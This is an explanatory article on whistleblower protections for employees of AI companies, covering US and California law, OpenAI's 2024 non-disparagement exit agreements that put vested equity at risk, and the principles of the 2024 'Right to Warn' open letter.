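# Whistleblower protections for AI employees as an early warning of dangerous AI

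## What binds AI employees to silence, and what whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing, or in some cases danger, through legally recognised channels. In the AI industry, the people with the most to report are the current and former employees and contractors ("insiders") of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped create a model will have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Governments can also learn about risks in other ways, such as by requiring audits and incident reports, but the United States mostly did not require these when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

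Whistleblower protections for AI employees matter most to people with short timelines, who think AI that can do most human intellectual work, or automate AI research, will probably arrive within a few years. Many of them expect the decisive systems to go first into internal deployment, where a company uses an AI system for its own work before releasing it or without releasing it at all. The first people able to notice a danger would then be employees of the company that built the system.

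### What insiders can know

Anyone can test a released model and read what its developer chooses to publish. Insiders also see test results for unreleased models, such as whether one can help a novice make a weapon or plan a cyberattack. They may know of a break-in, or of weak security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. They also hear internal disagreements, such as when a safety team asks for more time and management refuses.

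They can also compare a company's conduct with its published safety policy. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o in 2024, which became public because employees took their concerns to the press.

### What keeps them quiet

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means the employer may dismiss them at any time and for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Before Congress and the states passed protective statutes, people who spoke out risked losing their jobs and being blacklisted across the whole industry, according to Hesch's *Whistleblower Rights and Protections*.

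Contracts add further ties. A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, is a promise not to reveal non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. An example of each:

- An engineer who tells a friend the test scores of an unreleased model breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if the scores are excellent.
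- A former engineer who writes online that the company's published safety policy is too weak breaks a non-disparagement clause, though the post contains no secret.

Money can also keep employees silent. Staff at AI companies receive part of their pay as equity, a share in the company or in its profits. Equity is "vested" once the employee has earned it under the terms of employment, and someone who resigns would normally expect to keep it. A company can use vested equity as leverage through an exit agreement, the contract it asks a departing employee to sign. OpenAI did this when it made staff choose between lasting silence and their vested equity.

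Judges sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. But employees have to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled, and the prospect of a lawsuit is often enough to deter them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one AI employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels and thought dismissal less likely. These are two responses to an anonymous survey whose full results were still to come, so they show that the fear exists but are little evidence of how common it is.

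### What makes a disclosure protected

The law forbids retaliation for only some reports, which are called protected disclosures. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm imposed because someone made a report. To qualify for protection, a report must pass three tests, whose details vary by statute.

**What is reported.** Every statute names the kinds of misconduct it covers. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Few statutes cover all five. The danger category matters a great deal for AI because it can cover a serious hazard even when nobody has broken a law. The employee usually needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

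Whistleblower laws generally protect current and former employees. Some also cover applicants, interns and volunteers, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains, while others cover only employees. LawAI considers covering only employees a mistake for AI, because outside contractors do some of the frontier model testing and may be the first to find a problem.

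Wilson and colleagues distinguish three recipients of a disclosure: the employer, a government body, and the public, usually through the press. GAO notes that whistleblower laws generally require a report to government authorities and do not cover one to the public or the press. Many also cover reports to a supervisor. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its engineers, and could shield someone who published details that help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

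Failing one test is enough to lose protection. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, said that the company fired him in 2014 shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, did not protect him from retaliation. The ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules* reports that he did not qualify because he had not gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets.

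A worker who passes all three tests can still lose the job. The legal remedy comes afterwards, as an order to the employer to give the job back, pay lost wages, or compensate for other harm. Workers have from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the statute for federal employees to file a claim, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Decisions can take years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, according to Wilson and colleagues. Most of these laws also cover only harm at work, so they generally don't apply when, for example, a company sues a former employee for defamation.

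These tests separate whistleblowing in the legal sense from three things that resemble it:

- *Leaking* is passing confidential information to someone with no authority to receive it, typically a journalist. The leaker's motive may be identical to a whistleblower's, but the recipient usually puts the act outside the law's protection. One of the employees whom Wilson and colleagues quote thought that for urgent and significant concerns an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best, which is the route where the law helps least.
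- *Resigning in protest* signals that something is wrong without necessarily conveying what. The confidentiality agreement normally outlasts the job, so the person who resigns may be no freer to explain.
- *Internal dissent* is arguing against a decision within the company. It can amount to a protected disclosure if the employee tells a manager that the plan breaks a law. An employee who tells the same manager that the plan is reckless is, under most statutes, just disagreeing with the boss.

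### The law in 2024

No single federal statute protected all private-sector whistleblowers in 2024. Congress had legislated one field at a time, which Luskin traces from nuclear energy in 1978 to the federal government's own staff in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. OSHA alone handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes. Technology workers had no statute of their own, so an AI employee with a concern had to fit it under a law written for some other purpose.

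The main federal laws that might have protected AI employees dealt with financial misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose text appears in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders. The employee may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If the Department of Labor has not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee can take it to a federal court and ask for a jury trial. No employment contract can waive these rights, which is a strength given the agreements described above. But the act protects only employees of publicly traded companies and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, so it could cover Google's AI staff and not those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both private companies in 2024.

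Dodd-Frank has no such limit, and it is more generous in other ways. The National Law Review's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Lawyers* lists a deadline of six years, against 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley, and double back pay. But the employee's report must still concern a possible violation of securities law. Since the Somers ruling, the employee must also have reported it to the SEC before the retaliation happens, and the SEC's guidance, *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), specifies that the report must be in writing. An engineer who raises the matter internally first, as most companies ask, has no Dodd-Frank protection until they also report it to the SEC.

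A separate SEC rule, Rule 21F-17, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Even an unsuccessful attempt can be a violation. The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, an energy and technology firm, would pay $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* counts 22 such agreements and describes the case as the first against a private company that was neither a broker nor an investment adviser. So there was a precedent for applying the rule to an AI start-up's exit paperwork. However, only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it protects only communication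 with the SEC about securities law. A contract that forbade a former employee to tell a health agency about a dangerous model would not obviously break it.

State law mattered more in practice, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. LawAI calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their employees. The version in force from January 2024, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), covers reports on any subject if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law also bars employers from retaliating against employees they suspect are about to report, or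 against employees for refusing to take part in an illegal activity. An employee who wins can recover the job, lost wages, a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and attorney's fees.

That statute is broad, but it has three limits that affect AI staff. First, it protects employees, and it is unclear whether that includes independent contractors. Second, it forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting, but does not mention contracts. LawAI, discussing the same phrase in a later California bill, thinks it probably would not cover an individual NDA that is not part of a wider company policy. Third, the statute does not apply to an employer's action against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, which could include much of what a safety researcher knows. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly makes up for this limit. It gives immunity to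 a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### Dangerous but legal

Nearly all of these protections depend on a violation of law, and in 2024 hardly any law governed how a company built or tested an AI model. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, it can provide extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If a member of the testing team reports the results to the government in confidence, section 1102.5 does not apply unless the release broke some statute or regulation, and without that protection the company may fire the tester.

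American law contains some very broad prohibitions, especially on fraud, and California requires only that an employee have reasonable cause to believe someone has broken one. Bullock and Arnold describe a company that finds its model capable of devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. They concede that an enterprising prosecutor might prosecute the company successfully after a disaster. The false statements help an employee who reports the company, because a lawyer can argue that they were illegal. If the company released the same model but said nothing about the tests, employees would have less basis for claiming that it broke the law. Either way, the employee has to guess before reporting how a court will later classify the conduct, and a wrong guess may end their career.

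Company safety policies were voluntary, so breaching one was not in itself a violation of law. An employee could argue that the company had misled its investors by promising precautions it did not take, which would turn a safety complaint into a securities complaint. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, a company that had made no safety promises would have misled nobody, and its employees would have no protection for reporting the danger.

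Judge-made law did not reliably fill the gap either. Wilson and colleagues report that forty-four states recognise an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that offend public policy, but that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. According to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's official notice to employees, the state also protects employees who report unsafe conditions in their own workplace, even where no other violation is involved. This protection would not cover a report about a model that endangers people elsewhere.

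Legislators have given some other workers broader protection. Federal employees may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if it is legal, and railroad workers may report hazardous safety or security conditions. New York's general whistleblower law also covers serious public dangers, and Illinois now protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. In 2024 the staff of the leading AI companies, most of them in California, had no equivalent protection.

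## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep that promise secret. It warned them that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Vox made the agreement public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, had resigned that week, and outsiders were wondering why former staff said so little about the company. Five days later Vox published a second report by Piper, this time with the documents.

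### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "Profit Participation Units", its form of equity. According to Piper's explanation, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI*, many employees earned more in units than in salary, but they could not sell the units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company hosts. A February 2024 tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

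The pressure on a departing employee built up in stages:

1. On joining, the employee signed paperwork for the units. Under one clause, anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims", or the company would reduce their units to zero. A separate clause dealt with unvested units, so this one applied to units the employee had already earned.
2. The clause looked harmless. A general release is ordinarily a waiver in which the signer gives up the right to sue over past events. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought.
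3. On leaving, the employee received the release itself, a long contract with a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause, a ban on soliciting OpenAI's staff, and a duty not to "interfere" with its business relationships.
4. The company then pressed for a quick signature. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, according to the passage of Piper's second report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
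5. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him instead that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. He would still own the units but have no way to sell them.

OpenAI's documents also gave it sole discretion over who could sell in a tender offer and let it cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post about who had signed the exit agreement, quotes its main terms. The signer agreed to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This duty had no end date. A breach made the signer liable for all damages the company might incur, without limit. The signer also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper reports that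 even acknowledging the agreement was a violation.

By Piper's reading, a former employee could break the non-disparagement clause even by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could easily take a former employee's silence to mean that the person had no complaints.

The forum post estimates, from public records of who had worked at OpenAI, that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, though some of them turned out never to have received it. OpenAI had used non-disparagement clauses since at least 2017, when it was a non-profit and its staff had no equity to lose. The threat to equity dates from 2019.

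Non-disparagement clauses are common in the technology industry. Some companies put them in the offer letter, and others pay extra severance to people who sign. Many people in the industry were shocked that OpenAI offered departing employees only what they already owned in return for signing. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When Piper looked for other major companies that did the same, she found only TikTok.

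### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared building AI generally smarter than humans. In a statement quoted in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the paperwork and his communications with the company made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days unless he signed. He and his wife decided after much thought that his freedom to speak in future was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

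The forum user simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should reward Kokotajlo for this, and another user asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up. He replied that it was unclear how to value the units, but that they would probably have made up "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, though he had no particular revelation in mind and was not yet sure what he would say. He was also a bit scared of media attention.

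The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied after his refusal. He could say publicly that he did not trust OpenAI with the technology, but he could not disclose the internal facts that had led him to that view.

He seems to have kept the money in the end. According to simeon_c, Piper's reporting pushed OpenAI into giving the units back, but OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units.

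A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. The forum post lists three other former employees who were not bound by the agreement, but it does not make clear whether they refused or OpenAI never asked them. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the same month. He also declined to sign and says he passed up close to $1 million in unvested equity.

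### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He added that a team had been correcting the paperwork for the past month or so, and that worried former employees could contact him.

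Then Vox published the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president for people, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement that contained the lifelong clauses, and he signed papers with similar terms as late as 29 April 2024. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that holds the equity. Those documents included the 60-day rule and the discretion over tender offers. Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested Altman did know.

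The evidence against Altman is a little weaker than that. His signature proves that he approved a document giving the company these powers over vested units, but not that he had read the passages or knew his staff were using them to obtain promises of silence, since the non-disparagement clause was in a different document with Lightcap's name on it. thezvi grants that no chief executive can read every legal document, but finds the excuse unbelievable here, arguing that lawyers would not add terms this extreme without instructions. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

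Kwon and Lightcap can less easily claim ignorance, because they signed the papers that departing staff received. Kwon told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Bloomberg reported that both men joined Altman to answer staff questions at the company's weekly meeting on 22 May.

### Why an unused threat can still silence people

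Altman's main defence was that OpenAI had never carried out the threat. But if every departing employee complied, OpenAI would have had no reason to carry it out, even if it was willing to.

A simple calculation shows why an employee might give in to a threat that will probably come to nothing. The figures are invented. Suppose she holds $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel them if she refuses to sign. Her expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is

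0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000.

Now suppose a lawyer tells her that if the company did cancel the units, she would have a 70% chance of winning them back in court, at a cost of $150,000 in fees. She loses the units only if the company acts and the court then sides with it, but she pays the fees whenever the company acts:

(0.10 × 0.30 × $2,000,000) + (0.10 × $150,000) = $75,000.

So refusing still costs her $75,000 on average, even though she thinks the company is probably bluffing and a court would probably take her side. In return, she keeps the right to criticise her former employer, but she may never use that right, and it mostly benefits other people.

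The expected loss also understates the pressure on someone whose wealth is mostly in the units. Suppose they make up 85% of what her family owns, as Kokotajlo estimated for his own. The family is then worth about $2.35 million. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, which makes large losses disproportionately harmful. On that assumption, the family would pay up to about 17% of its wealth (1 − 0.15^0.1) to eliminate the original 10% risk. That is roughly $407,000, twice the expected loss.

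Some former employees did worry about money. Piper found them constantly anxious that the company would shut them out of tender offers, and many of those she spoke to were also afraid of Altman. But one signer, evidently Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in the comments on the forum post that she could not recall financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

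Barnes thought other pressures mattered more. Confidentiality agreements already barred criticism based on what a person had seen inside the company. Companies could also retaliate informally, such as by becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. And researchers generally wanted to be neutral experts, not campaigners. Her account deserves weight because she had signed the agreement and had little reason to defend it. But she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, so by 2024 the company had less leverage over her than over someone still waiting to sell in a tender offer.

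Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI employee who had signed, pointed out in the same discussion that enforcing the agreement would have made the company look extremely bad. He therefore thought its main effect depended on how constrained each person felt, which is hard for outsiders to observe. Some signers may not have noticed the clause.

The forum post raised particular concern about former staff who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. Hilton replied that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway. That is fair, but someone who chooses to be neutral is in a different position from someone whose contract forbids criticism, and the secrecy clause kept the public from telling them apart.

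A case from 2026 helps separate the threat to vested equity from the ordinary effects of holding it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July with about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until some time after the company went public. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Ho still said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell while they could. He risked lowering the value of his shares, but the restriction on selling them did not depend on his silence. His criticism was also about finance, which may be easier to voice than an accusation that a former employer is being reckless.

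Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Coxon lost a large payment because he left early, and would have lost it whatever he went on to say or sign. OpenAI's 2024 terms, by contrast, threatened departing employees' vested equity over what they said.

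### Whether a court would have enforced the terms

Several people with legal knowledge doubted that the agreement would hold up in court. Their main argument was that a contract generally binds only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. Employees who signed the release only kept units they already owned, so a court could find that OpenAI had given them nothing in return for lifelong silence.

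OpenAI could have argued that the units were always conditional, since the original paperwork required a general release. But that term normally means only a waiver of claims, and courts dislike it when one party surprises the other with new conditions. The company would have had a better case if its paperwork had defined "general release" unusually broadly, or if it had offered something extra, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee.

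OpenAI's public defence further weakened its legal position. The company now claimed that employees would have kept their equity whether or not they signed. Oliver Habryka, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, asked what employees had then received for signing.

The clause's breadth was another problem, because a court may refuse to enforce a lifelong promise never to criticise a company in any way, either as an unreasonable restraint on speech or because it would deter whistleblowers. thezvi, who is not a lawyer, also thought it would be strange for California, which voids agreements not to work for a competitor, to uphold this clause. Barnes wrote that, according to more recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

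None of this helped departing employees much when they signed, because they had as little as seven days to find a lawyer and no court ruling to rely on. When few people test a right in court, others become less sure they have it.

### The release memo and what it left in force

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

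The release reached "a majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg. The forum post, published about a week later, reported only five known public confirmations and a suspicion that OpenAI had left others out. Piper replied in the comments that she was quite confident the company had released nearly everyone. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the memo. All of them later told her they were free, and she saw no reason for OpenAI to have singled them out. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive the message, but the company released them when they asked.

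Her evidence is better than a count of public statements, because people had reasons to keep quiet even after their release. One person who had left in the non-profit years received the email and wanted to say so, but noticed that he was apparently still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed. He asked the company for permission and got it.

Even so, the memo left several restrictions in place:

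- **Mutual clauses.** Where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, both promises stood. Piper knew that this applied to Sutskever and thought it likely that it applied to Anthropic's leadership, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If she was right, some of the people best able to judge OpenAI's safety work, now running a rival company, were still under a promise not to criticise it. These were also the agreements a court was most likely to uphold, since each side had given something.
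- **Confidentiality.** The duty not to reveal internal information remained.
- **Tender offers.** The company did not give up its discretion over who could sell. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. That is a forecast, and it covered people who joined a competitor without mentioning people who criticised the company.

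The wording of the emails varied too. Some released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause outright, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves OpenAI room to change its mind. Barnes noted that the original contract required both parties to sign any amendment, so the legal status of an informal email was unclear.

### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

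Some whistleblowers thought OpenAI's own corrections were not enough. On 1 July 2024 they wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging "systemic violations" of the rule against impeding reports to the agency. A letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) lists their four main allegations. They said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also said employees had to keep the agreements containing the violations secret and waive the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

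The last charge resembles the 2023 Monolith Resources case. But the complaint could address only part of the problem, because the agreements mainly prevented people from warning the public and other parts of government about AI, and the SEC's rule does not cover those warnings. The whistleblowers wanted enforcement even if OpenAI was already making reforms, because they thought other AI companies would otherwise keep signalling that staff must honour a "code of silence".

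Members of Congress from both parties took up the matter. On 22 July five senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman. Kwon answered on 31 July with three main assurances:

- OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. It had told them so in May and again in July, when it also updated the relevant documents.
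- The employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency, and prohibited retaliation against those who raised issues.
- Since March 2024 employees had been able to raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety, through an "Integrity Line".

The first assurance was broader than the May announcement, which had made an exception for mutual clauses. The second covered every kind of government agency, which was more than the SEC rule required.

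Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sent Altman his own letter about the nondisclosure agreements on 1 August. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked for the evidence behind Kwon's assurances. They wanted copies of the May and July messages, the revised documents, and every version of the handbook since January 2022. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it.

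A handbook that permits employees to report to the government may not protect them if they have signed a contract that forbids it. Among other questions, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI which document would govern, and gave the company until 22 August to reply.

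## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the demands that followed

Eighteen days after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies to let staff warn outsiders about dangerous AI and to promise not to punish those who did. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind.

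The group grew out of conversations that began when Kokotajlo disclosed that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees free of charge. Lessig discussed the possible scope of the right in Frazier, Lessig and Patja's *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (2024), a podcast recorded later that month.

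### The signers and their argument

Seven signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and the letter said that some signers reasonably feared retaliation. As thezvi points out, the signers were a small share of everyone who had worked at OpenAI, which makes the letter poor evidence of what most staff thought.

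Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

The signers argued that AI companies held much non-public information about what their systems could and could not do, how adequate their safeguards were, and how likely different kinds of harm were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ziegler, one of the organisers, spoke of "strong incentives to barrel ahead without adequate caution" in O'Brien's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*.

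The signers added that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable "so long as there is no effective government oversight". But confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The condition at the start of that passage matters because the public would depend less on employees if governments required audits and incident reports and had people able to understand them.

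The signatories defined the risks broadly, from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. On extinction, the letter's footnotes quote the companies' own statements, including OpenAI's that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

### Why they asked for promises

The signers addressed their demands to "advanced AI companies" and did not ask legislatures to act. VentureBeat described the four principles as ones the companies would "voluntarily agree" to. Saunders wrote in a commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, "These are principles, not laws." He hoped that both laws and company policies would move towards them, and conceded that putting them into practice would require more detail.

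A company's promise has one large advantage over a law, because the company can waive its own confidentiality agreement immediately and for disclosures that few legislatures would protect. But the company can also withdraw the promise or find another reason to dismiss someone. thezvi doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible.

Hilton explained why the signers thought employees had to be free to speak even if companies made good safety commitments. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. He considered it well drafted and thorough, but said the teams might get too little time to carry it out properly. The public would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could complain only to the company.

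### What each principle would allow

Saunders sorts information into layers. The outermost is public information and personal opinion. The next is confidential information, which is everything non-public, including internal discussions. Confidential information includes a further layer of trade secrets and other intellectual property, meaning details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. The principles differ mainly in which of these layers an employee could disclose, and to whom.

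In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company finds that an unreleased model can carry out most steps of an attack on a power grid. The company's published policy promises thorough testing, but managers have given her team one week.

#### Principle 1: no contract or penalty against risk-related criticism

The letter asked AI companies not to "enter into or enforce" any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".

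After leaving, the tester could write that the published policy is too weak and that she does not trust her former employer to follow it. She could not mention the test result or the one-week limit, because both are confidential. The principle also wouldn't cover complaints unrelated to risk, such as one about her pay.

A ban on "hindering" benefits covers more than cancelling them. It would also stop a company from excluding a critic from a share sale, which Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not ruled out. But it protects only benefits she has already earned. If she criticised the company while still employed and lost her job or her unvested shares, she would have to rely on the other principles.

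Suppose the company offers her an extra $100,000 to sign a mutual non-disparagement agreement. This is a borderline case because, unlike OpenAI's departing staff, she is free to refuse and would receive something in return. The letter's wording still rules out the part of the agreement that covers risk, because the company would be entering into a contract that forbids criticism about risk. It would also have barred OpenAI from using the mutual clauses it left in force in May 2024 to stop such criticism.

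#### Principle 2: a verifiably anonymous route

The company would set up an anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators, and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".

The tester could now pass on the result itself. She could not publish it under this principle, or use the process to disclose trade secrets unrelated to her concern.

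Saunders imagines a report going at the same time to every director, to an official at a relevant regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, and to a technically trained person at a government body without regulatory powers. Management then cannot bury the report before anyone else sees it. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single director who can tell who is calling. The independent organisation would have to keep the details secret, but ideally it would be credible enough to announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

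Neither Saunders nor the letter explains how an employee could verify that a report would be anonymous. Even perfect software might not hide who sent it. If only three people have seen the tester's result, a report that describes it narrows the search to those three. A vaguer report would protect her better but give the board and the regulator less to investigate.

#### Principle 3: a culture of open criticism

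The company would let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public, as well as with the recipients named in principle 2, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

Saunders reads this as allowing employees to disclose most confidential information. The tester could tell a reporter that managers had allowed her team only a week, because that fact would not help anyone copy the model, but she could not describe how the company trained it. Saunders also wanted companies to do more than tolerate disclosures. In his example, a company would violate the principle if it invited staff to post monthly about their safety work, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimanded those who posted anything negative. An employee who used the post to attack her manager over something unrelated would be misusing it.

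The test score is harder to classify. It could show competitors what is achievable, and the prompts behind it could help an attacker, but it doesn't reveal how to build the model. The company would probably call all of it a trade secret. Whether she could publish the score depends on what "appropriately" means, and the letter does not specify who decides.

#### Principle 4: publishing after other routes have failed

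The 2024 right-to-warn letter asks AI companies not to retaliate against current or former employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". Saunders applies this protection to all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets.

The letter's signers went beyond ordinary whistleblower law by asking companies to tolerate disclosures to the press and the public, which the law usually treats as leaks.

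Under the right-to-warn letter, employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should raise concerns there first. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". A company could therefore reduce its exposure to public disclosures by building the process described in principle 2.

In Saunders's example, company policy allows 30 days for a response to an anonymous report. An employee waits, hears nothing, and then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. He contrasts her with someone the principle would not protect, who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

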